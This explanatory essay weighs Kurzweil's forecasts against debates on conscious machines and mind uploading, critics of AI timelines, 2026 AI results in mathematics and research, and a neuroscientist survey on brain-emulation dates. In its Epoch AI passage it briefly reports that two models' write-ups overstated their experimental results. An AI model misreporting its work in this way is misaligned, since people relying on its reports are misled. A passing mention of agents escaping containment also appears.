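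His positive argument starts from the body. He argues that the brain continually predicts the signals it receives, including those from the heart, gut and other organs, and uses the predictions to keep the body alive. Emotions, on this account, are how this regulation feels from the inside, which would explain why they feel good or bad. The same work of staying alive goes on inside every cell, which, unlike a car factory, constantly rebuilds its own parts.

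Seth's account could explain a lot about why human experience is the way it is without showing that only living things can have experiences. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely on AI's current path but more plausible if engineers make machines more like brains or living things. He does not claim to have proved that conscious machines are impossible, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

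Researchers are divided. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, lists several prominent theorists who, like Seth, think conscious AI is far off if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. Those figures concern AI in general. Someone who doubts that a chatbot is conscious could still expect a detailed copy of a brain to be conscious.

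### Gómez-Marín's review of Kurzweil

Àlex Gómez-Marín, a physicist and neuroscientist, reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book in Nature. According to Huxley's *The Gospel According to Kurzweil*, Gómez-Marín accused Kurzweil of constantly confusing computation with intelligence and consciousness, and of treating anything that behaves like a human as human. In *The false religion of transhumanism*, he makes the same complaint about the wider movement to transcend human biology through technology. He says its members treat doing as being, and simulating something as creating it.

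He is right that behaviour alone does not settle whether a copy is conscious or whether it is the original person. But Kurzweil had conceded much of this long before, in *Who am I?* (2002), where he wrote that no detector of consciousness can avoid philosophical assumptions. He expected people to accept machines as conscious because they would give all the familiar emotional cues. He called this a political and psychological prediction, not something scientists could verify.

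Huxley also reports Gómez-Marín's objection that Kurzweil neglects quantum processes in the brain. If such processes matter, copying a brain could be far harder, but not necessarily impossible. An exact simulation of 50 interacting two-state quantum particles may have to track 2^50 numbers, or about a thousand trillion, and every extra particle doubles the total. An ordinary computer can still calculate the probabilities of the outcomes in principle. To show that copying a brain is impossible, Gómez-Marín would need evidence that the brain depends on a physical process that even unlimited computing power could not reproduce.

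### The same causes, the same effects

When the philosopher Shannon Vallor questioned comparisons between AI and human minds, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked why a silicon machine could not perform the brain's computations. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* describes the exchange. Bengio's question fairly challenges anyone who treats neurons as magical, but it does not answer Nicolelis or Seth, who doubt that computation is what matters.

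In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers replies more carefully by imagining that each neuron is replaced with an artificial part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. The parts would also copy anything else in the brain that affects its activity. He accepts that no program could reproduce a neuron's behaviour if that behaviour is noncomputable. If it is computable, the finished copy has the same pattern of causes and effects as the brain, so it behaves the same way.

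Chalmers then asks what would happen to consciousness if surgeons replaced the parts one by one. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, someone could lose most of their colour vision, for instance, while sincerely insisting that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. He adds that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so silicon is no more mysterious.

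Seth reports two objections. The philosopher Ned Block says the argument is circular. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the replacements would change it, and people do not always notice changes in their own experience. Others, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that anyone could make a perfect silicon replacement, because a neuron's signals are closely tied to its metabolism. An imperfect replacement would change the person's behaviour, so the puzzle of someone behaving normally while their experience fades would never arise.

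Cao's examples show how much an artificial neuron would have to reproduce, but not that any particular effect is impossible to reproduce. Seth and Chalmers both accept that an artificial system would be conscious if it physically implemented the relevant brain mechanisms in enough detail. They disagree about whether a program running on a digital computer could do this. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like chess, which is still chess when a computer simulates it, whereas Seth suspects it is more like rain, which a computer can simulate but not produce.

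Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I do think consciousness transfer could be possible!" She is unsure whether researchers can extend today's connectome-based models to a whole brain. Even a successful model could not show that a copy would feel anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a researcher in Fiete's lab, agrees that a very detailed simulation might be conscious, but she would not consider herself meaningfully alive if she existed only as thoughts on a computer.

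### If the original survives

Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him, and the copy is conscious and has all his memories. Chalmers calls the two of them BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body and will naturally think he is Dave. If he is right, DigiDave is someone else. Killing BioDave would not obviously turn DigiDave into Dave, so a scan that destroys the brain might kill the patient and leave a convincing replacement.

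Kurzweil described the same problem in 2002. He imagined someone waking him with the good news that they had copied him into a more durable form and no longer needed his old body. He wrote that he "may beg to differ", an objection that would apply even if the copy were perfect.

One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave died, which makes one person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that when one person splits into two, strict identity matters less than a kind of survival that the original can have in both. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, though it doesn't settle which of the two owns Dave's house. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed.

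The question matters a great deal to people who want to upload their minds to live longer, one of the main motives described in *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024). A copy that carried on Dave's work might comfort his family, but it would not extend his life if it was not him.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with artificial parts that work identically, so there are never two Daves at once. After one month he still seems to be Dave, and after two months as well. If no single month ends his life, the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. A critic who denies this must say either that one small replacement kills him or that he survives to a smaller and smaller degree.

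Kurzweil supports the idea by arguing that bodies already replace themselves. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he writes that although neurons persist, their molecules turn over within a month, so a person is completely replaced within months. This is an exaggeration, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life and some of their proteins for years. People do survive the loss of much of their original material, but the body replaces molecules with others of the same kind inside a living cell. If Seth is right that life matters, a silicon part is a different kind of replacement, and a smooth transition does not make it safe.

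Speed is another difficulty for gradual replacement. If a person can survive replacement over 100 months, they may also survive it over 100 hours, and then 100 seconds. Chalmers cannot see why any particular speed should be fatal, but at the limit the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. That is destructive uploading, which the example of BioDave and DigiDave made look like death. A defender of gradual replacement can answer that the intermediate stages preserve the person, much as a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one at a time. But if someone kept the old planks and rebuilt the first ship from them, there would again be two candidates for the original.

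Kurzweil noticed in 2002 that the argument can also be reversed. If copying someone and destroying the original ends that person's life, then gradual replacement does too, because it finishes in the same state. By that reasoning, the body's natural turnover would also end everyone's life repeatedly, and he left the puzzle unsolved. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement and calls it the safest form of uploading. It would be safest only in this philosophical sense, because surgeons would have to work in a living brain. Replacing 86 billion neurons in ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second.

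### What experiments could settle

Researchers can test Nicolelis's claim about behaviour by comparing digital models of a neuron with the living cell. If adding detail to the models shrinks their errors until they are no larger than the neuron's own variation, his claim becomes hard to defend for that neuron. An error that persists however much detail is added would support him, though the cause might be something nobody had measured. A faithful emulation of a whole animal would be much stronger evidence against him. The lack of one so far is only weak evidence for him, because so much data is missing.

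Seth proposes measuring how much the brain's large-scale activity depends on finer details. A programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the voltages on the chip. Neuroscientists could check whether they can predict a brain's activity equally well without knowing the chemical state of its cells. The result would make Seth's view more or less plausible but could not settle whether an emulation feels anything.

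Consciousness is harder to test because other people can observe only what someone says and does, and what happens in their brain. If a patient with an artificial piece of visual cortex reported that colours had faded, that would be useful evidence that the replacement was not good enough. But a patient with a perfect replacement would say that nothing had changed, whether or not their experience had, because the part would send the same signals to the rest of the brain, including the areas that produce speech. A scientific theory of consciousness might help, but Lienkaemper points out that one that worked for human brains might not apply to machines.

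Experiments may be unable to settle questions of personal identity. Scientists could confirm that BioDave and DigiDave both remember Dave's childhood and expect to go home to his family, and they could establish exactly which of Dave's cells each contains. People who agreed on all those facts could still disagree about whether Dave had moved into the computer.

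## Were computer scientists right to doubt the forecasts for AI?

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI does not depend on the disputes about copying minds, because a machine can prove a theorem whether or not it is conscious. The computer scientists who doubted the forecast mostly argued that AI needed discoveries nobody was close to making, or that each improvement would be harder than the last. Some expected machines to overtake people eventually and objected only to the idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

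### A slog of centuries

In 2008 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Kurzweil in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, which has the same title as Linden's later essay. He agreed that defeating death would be good and that known physics does not rule out superintelligent machines. But he guessed that reaching human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with some chance of a surprise. He was not convinced that the Singularity would happen before 2300.

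Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how to solve it. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. He did not spend his life on it, because much easier questions were still open and someone would probably have to answer them first. He thought the same was true of AI. He had studied machine learning and programmed football-playing robots, and he thought the field was making exciting progress but had a long way to go.

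Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in a comment on the post that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky wrote that aeroplanes still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. This is a good objection to a forecast of centuries, but it also applies to a forecast of 2029. Yudkowsky accepted that his argument left the date very uncertain in both directions.

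AI has since answered one of the easier questions on the way to P versus NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both combine products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of these products, which lets a computer take shortcuts, while the permanent adds them all. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic released a proof of this conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width.

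Aaronson has changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (September 2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on which events should alarm them, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving the most famous problems in mathematics. "The wild prophecies have come true," he wrote, and he has lost patience with people who answer each advance by naming something AI cannot do yet. His 2008 guess looks badly wrong, even though machines do not yet match people at everything. If human-level AI had been centuries away, it would have been very surprising for machines to prove theorems in 2026 that had defeated specialists for decades.

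### Software without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves's main doubts concerned brain science, but they also thought engineers were unlikely to build the equivalent of a brain from scratch by 2045. According to AI Impacts' outline of their argument, they thought AI research was far from doing so, was not improving exponentially, and faced the same complexity brake as neuroscience.

The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, expected large networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete even if nobody improved the neurons. But he thought human-like intelligence would have to wait for brain science, where researchers kept discovering new complications. He compared this to astronomy in the space age, when astronomers enlarged the known universe faster than engineers improved their rockets.

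Engineers then took the route Allen and Greaves had considered unlikely. The artificial neuron in today's language models multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Researchers had settled on this design by 1960. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls such units "extraordinarily primitive models of neurons" compared with what neuroscientists have learned since. AI researchers did borrow a few ideas from the brain. In 1979, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima used studies of the visual cortex to design a network that recognised shapes wherever they appeared in an image. But those studies were decades old when deep learning took off in 2012, and most of the later gains came from larger networks, more data and better training.

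In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem simple to explain but mathematically deep. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had mixed feelings in August, when OpenAI's next results included work on a subject he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

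In October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so roughly 9 percent of the attempts produced a solution or progress. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. The organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science are now asking researchers how it should change. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026)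 urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it.

AI has also advanced quickly at longer practical tasks. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software.

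Mathematics and programming suit AI especially well because a computer can often check the answer, so a network can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn which attempts worked. Results in these fields are therefore weaker evidence about work that is hard to score. They are still strong evidence against Allen and Greaves, who were right that faster chips would not be enough but wrong about where the software would come from. Kurzweil was wrong about this too, since he expected most of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

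### Exponentials and slow robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought forecasters were making a different mistake by assuming that exponential growth would continue. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) lists this error as "exponentialism". The storage in a $400 iPod doubled from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 in 2003, and reached 160 by 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year held 256. Engineers could have built more storage, but few people owned enough music and photos to need it.

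Brooks applied this warning to deep learning, whose success he called "an isolated event" after thirty years of work. He also warned against assuming that a program with one human skill also has related skills. Software that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in the park" could not determine whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Language models can now answer that question easily, and their performance kept rising for years as companies trained larger networks. The iPod comparison failed partly because buyers had enough storage for their music, whereas companies kept finding uses for more capable AI.

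Since 2018 Brooks has published an annual check of his dated predictions. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but concedes that he had no idea it would be language models. He still thinks these models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate, and are useful only when engineers constrain them, but he accepts that coding assistants have made real progress.

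Brooks's predictions about physical machines have held up much better. He wrote in 2018 that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no one has built a robot that reliably helps elderly people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. He still expects no AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Many of his predictions give only the earliest date something could arrive, so they fail only if it arrives sooner. This makes them easier to get right, although many companies had promised these machines sooner.

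In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks argued that forecasters confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. He estimated that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks told him he was making the mistake of thinking this time is different. More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, so Brooks's 20-year figure looks too long for casual use, though it may be closer for businesses that have to reorganise their work. His point about hardware is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with AI than for Kurzweil's date for AI itself, because a new model can spread over the internet in a day, while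 a brain implant needs factories, trials and surgeons.

### How the forecasters scored

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September.

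These results favour Kurzweil's general view that people underestimate fast trends, but they cover only a year and a half, and his longer record is mixed. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009, most from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct and 2 percent wrong.

Outsiders gave him much lower marks. For *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. They judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A separate group of volunteers judged 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil had correctly expected short-range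 wireless links between devices, for example, but had wrongly expected people to create most text by dictation.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. This time the volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false. Armstrong considered an even split between right and wrong quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead. It probably is, since many of the statements were specific and would have sounded strange in 1999. But the results give no reason to trust the exact dates Kurzweil gives for events twenty years ahead.

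Kurzweil's predictions about computing came closer than his predictions about the brain. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected a $1,000 machine to match this by 2020, which was too early. A $699 graphics card released that year performed about 3 × 10^13 standard operations per second, roughly 1/300 of the speed he forecast. The card was faster at the simpler arithmetic that AI programs use, but still fell short of his forecast.

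The difference is clearest in the growth rates. The table compares Kurzweil's 2005 claim of yearly doubling with his later figure for computing and with Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for brain data.

| Quantity | Claimed growth over 20 years | Growth at the later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1,000,000-fold | 33,000-fold (doubling every 16 months) |
| Capacity to collect brain data | 1,000,000-fold | 25-fold (fivefold per decade) |

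Computing fell short of the claim by a factor of about 30, and brain data by a factor of about 40,000.

A machine may already have passed the Turing test, which Kurzweil expected to happen by 2029. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. Kurzweil's own standard is stricter, because the rules of his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 call for two-hour interviews.

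### Naam's ceiling

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued that a smarter-than-human AI would not quickly make itself vastly smarter. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, so a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design.

If the work needed to build an AI equals the square of its intelligence, a team with an intelligence of 1 needs 4 units of work to build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time, or 8 units, which is enough to build an AI with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, an improvement of about 40 percent. The new AI can do 11.3 units and build one with an intelligence of 3.36, an improvement of 19 percent. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the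 first AI, because an AI at that level does 16 units of work and needs all 16 to build its equal.

Naam gave Intel as a real example. The company uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which help it design the next generation. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

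In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, when a capable AI could obtain more computers or work for longer. In an earlier version of Naam's essay, the AI produced a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, and Gwern pointed out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

The ceiling also depends on assuming that every AI starts from nothing. If each one adds its work to what its predecessors did, the numbers above become 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6. Intelligence then grows without limit, but by a nearly constant amount per generation rather than explosively. If computing power also doubles every generation, intelligence eventually doubles every generation too, even though the problem is exactly as hard as Naam supposed.

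Gwern also argues that an AI rarely needs perfect answers. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem whose difficulty can grow very rapidly with size. Yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Small advantages also add up. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 percent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

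Gwern therefore has the stronger argument about a low ceiling, though this does not show that AI will improve quickly. Naam's other main reason for doubt was that he thought companies had no incentive to build thinking machines, because nobody wants a car or a search engine with its own opinions. He meant sentient machines, but companies turned out to have a very large incentive to pursue general ability without aiming for sentience.

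### Is AI improvement running away?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, always thought machines would surpass people, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. His 2018 book *2062* is named after the year by which the experts he surveyed thought machines would probably match people.

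Walsh pointed out that a system can improve itself forever and still gain very little. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never more than doubles. Speed alone would not help either, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He also saw no reason why growth should take off at the level of human intelligence in particular. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who had made many of the same points a year earlier, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agreed that runaway growth might never happen but considered it more likely than Walsh did.

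Walsh stressed the difference between doing a task well and getting better at improving oneself. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition did not improve deep learning, which people had to improve themselves. This was true in 2016, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

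In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

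If AI speeds up progress by helping to build better AI, that is the first step towards a runaway, but a runaway needs the speed-up to repeat. Suppose AI's abilities double in eight months, and the doubling time then falls to four months and stays there. Growth is then faster but still exponential, with eight doublings in the next 32 months. If the doubling time instead halves after every doubling, to four months, two months, one month and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into the sixteen months from the start. A single measured acceleration is compatible with either pattern.

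The philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasters need strong evidence for the second pattern because such growth rarely lasts. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted that the population, now a little over eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

He also expects good ideas to get harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. Companies kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, because each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. The slowest part of a process also limits how fast the whole can go. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

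Such bottlenecks appear to be real. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Still, a tenfold limit on the speedup is not very reassuring, because it would allow a decade of AI research in a year. Thorstad's objections make endless acceleration unlikely, but they are much weaker against a few years of very rapid progress.

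Tests of whether AI can do the creative part of the research have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) instead gave models open-ended research tasks and measured how efficiently they used computing power for experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. In late 2026, AI seems to be very good at choosing experiments for a task someone has set, but much worse at inventing a new method.

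### What faster AI means for the brain forecasts

Experts still don't expect broad human-level ability until well after 2029. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Todd's results are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late. But "every occupation" is a demanding standard, since AI lagging in just one would delay the date.

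Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is therefore still reasonable for a machine that outdoes people at most intellectual tasks, but riskier for one that outdoes them at everything. Few of his critics would have conceded this ten years ago, but they can no longer argue that AI must progress slowly because brain science does.

The same independence means that AI's success is not direct evidence for Kurzweil's other dates. Even if a machine passed his two-hour Turing test tomorrow, the largest finished brain map would still be a fly's. AI could make the later predictions come true sooner only by speeding up the research and engineering they depend on.

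## When do neuroscientists expect a human brain emulation, and could AI bring it forward?

Most forecasts that give a date for brain emulation come from enthusiasts or the critics who answer them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed a wider range of neuroscientists, 312 in all, for *What are memories made of?* Between August and October 2024, they asked how brains store memories and when someone would emulate the brains of a worm, a mouse and a human. They defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal processes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

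For each species, participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that at least one emulation would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These medians imply a 50 percent chance of a digital worm and a 10 percent chance of a digital mouse by 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the Singularity. The chance of a digital human doesn't reach 10 percent until 2075.

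The dates for a human emulation are less precise than they look, because participants had to pick from a list. The options were ten years apart up to 2095, followed only by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected a human emulation in either 2115 or 2135 had to answer 2125.

### Where neuroscientists think memories are

An emulation that behaves like a particular animal has to preserve what that animal learned, so when one could be built depends partly on how the brain stores memories. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram, and they have good evidence that long-term memories do not need continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients still have their memories afterwards.

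In 2012 researchers labelled neurons in the mouse hippocampus that were active while the animal learned to fear something. When they later switched those neurons on with light, the mouse behaved as if it remembered. Other groups have since erased memories and created artificial ones. By 2016 several leaders of this research wrote of "a clear consensus" that engrams (memory traces) are stored in specific assemblies of synapses.

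Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that 70.5 percent of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular or subcellular details. But only 45.6 percent agreed that scientists could, even in principle, read one non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1 percent disagreed. The memory could be as simple as a password or the route through a maze, and the snapshot included even the state of individual molecules.

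At least a quarter or so of the participants must therefore have placed memories in the synapses without agreeing that a snapshot would be enough to read one. These views are compatible, just as a hard disk keeps its files when the power is off, but someone who does not know the file format cannot open them. When participants chose what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5 percent picked recordings of changing brain activity and 43 percent picked information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

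They did not agree on how much detail a scan would have to capture. Most thought it could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules, and most thought it would have to show structures about 500 nanometres across. Opinion was split between those limits, although a majority wanted at least some information about the types and locations of individual molecules, which an ordinary wiring diagram doesn't contain.

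Experiments give reason for the uncertainty. Many synapses sit on tiny knobs called dendritic spines, which disappear when researchers chill mature hippocampal tissue and return in the same places when it warms up. People's memories survive deep cooling, so the spines may not be the only place where the information is kept. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues draw a comparison with genetics, where biologists know that a codon, a group of three DNA letters, specifies one building block of a protein. Memory researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. The Transmitter likewise describes a "conceptual chasm" between research on the molecular changes that make memories last and research on how brains represent information.

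### What a median of 40 percent hides

Participants also considered aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which researchers fix a brain's structure with chemicals and then store the brain at a very low temperature. Asked to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal, the median participant gave a 41 percent chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories.

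An emulation that reproduces the animal's remembered behaviour would take far more information, yet participants' median estimate was almost the same, at 40 percent. For this estimate, they assumed that modellers had a detailed map of the preserved brain but activity recordings only from other members of the species. If the modellers also had recordings from the same animal before it died, the median rose to 62 percent.

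The 40 percent is participants' estimate of the chance that the structure of one perfectly preserved animal brain would be enough, in theory, to emulate it. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* misreported it as the chance that people might one day emulate a human brain. Participants gave their expectations for human emulation as dates.

The median for decoding memories is also far from most participants' estimates, which clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. One group thinks memories would probably survive preservation, and the other thinks they almost certainly would not. Many participants seem not to have known about this split, because they tended to expect their colleagues' estimates to be high or low like their own.

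The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the dates, since an emulation cannot be more likely to exist by 2200 than to be possible at all. The median participant was 90 percent confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200, but gave only a 62 percent chance that anyone could in theory build a memory-preserving emulation of an animal, even with a complete map and recordings from the same individual. The two medians may come partly from different people, but more likely, many participants had a looser kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates, or assumed emulation was possible and considered only when it would happen. Some complained in their comments that the word "emulation" was ambiguous, and others called their own answers "wild speculation".

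### Who answered, and who asked

The researchers recruited two groups. Of the 273 people they reached who had published on engrams or related subjects, 33 replied (12.1 percent). Of the 3,830 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, 279 replied (7.3 percent). Only 230 people from both groups finished the questionnaire.

So few people replied that the results could be badly skewed if those excited by uploading were more likely to take part. The invitation reduced that risk by mentioning only the neuroscience of memory, and the researchers paid $75 to each engram expert and $20 to each COSYNE participant who finished. Skew from the participants' backgrounds is harder to rule out. Nearly nine in ten came from COSYNE, and people who model brains mathematically may find a digital brain a more natural idea than other biologists do. The engram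 experts were less optimistic about decoding memories from a preserved brain, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent for the COSYNE group. The difference was not statistically significant, but 33 engram experts are too few to show that the two groups agree.

All three researchers have an interest in brain preservation. They disclose in their preprint that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation and that Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death. The work was funded by CryoDAO, an association whose board includes Kendziorra. Zeleznikow-Johnston, who criticised Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly, wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

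Someone who sells long-term storage benefits if customers believe that a preserved brain keeps its memories, but does not need revival to come soon. These interests are therefore a stronger reason for caution about the 40 percent figure than about the year 2125. The team published the questionnaire and all the responses, so readers can check the wording and the analysis.

The survey's timing may have had a small effect on the answers. The COSYNE group received its invitations on 3 October 2024, the day Nature published the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, which predicted feeding behaviour from a map of a dead fly's brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that the model may have made participants more hopeful about what brain structure can reveal. The engram experts had finished the survey two weeks before the model was published.

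### Why the experts' dates differ

Other specialists have given much earlier dates. The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that scientists now consider human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if", and that it is likely a few decades away. Schons expects readers of his essay to live to see it. If "a few decades" means the 2050s or 2060s, that is earlier than the year by which the median survey participant gave emulation a 10 percent chance.

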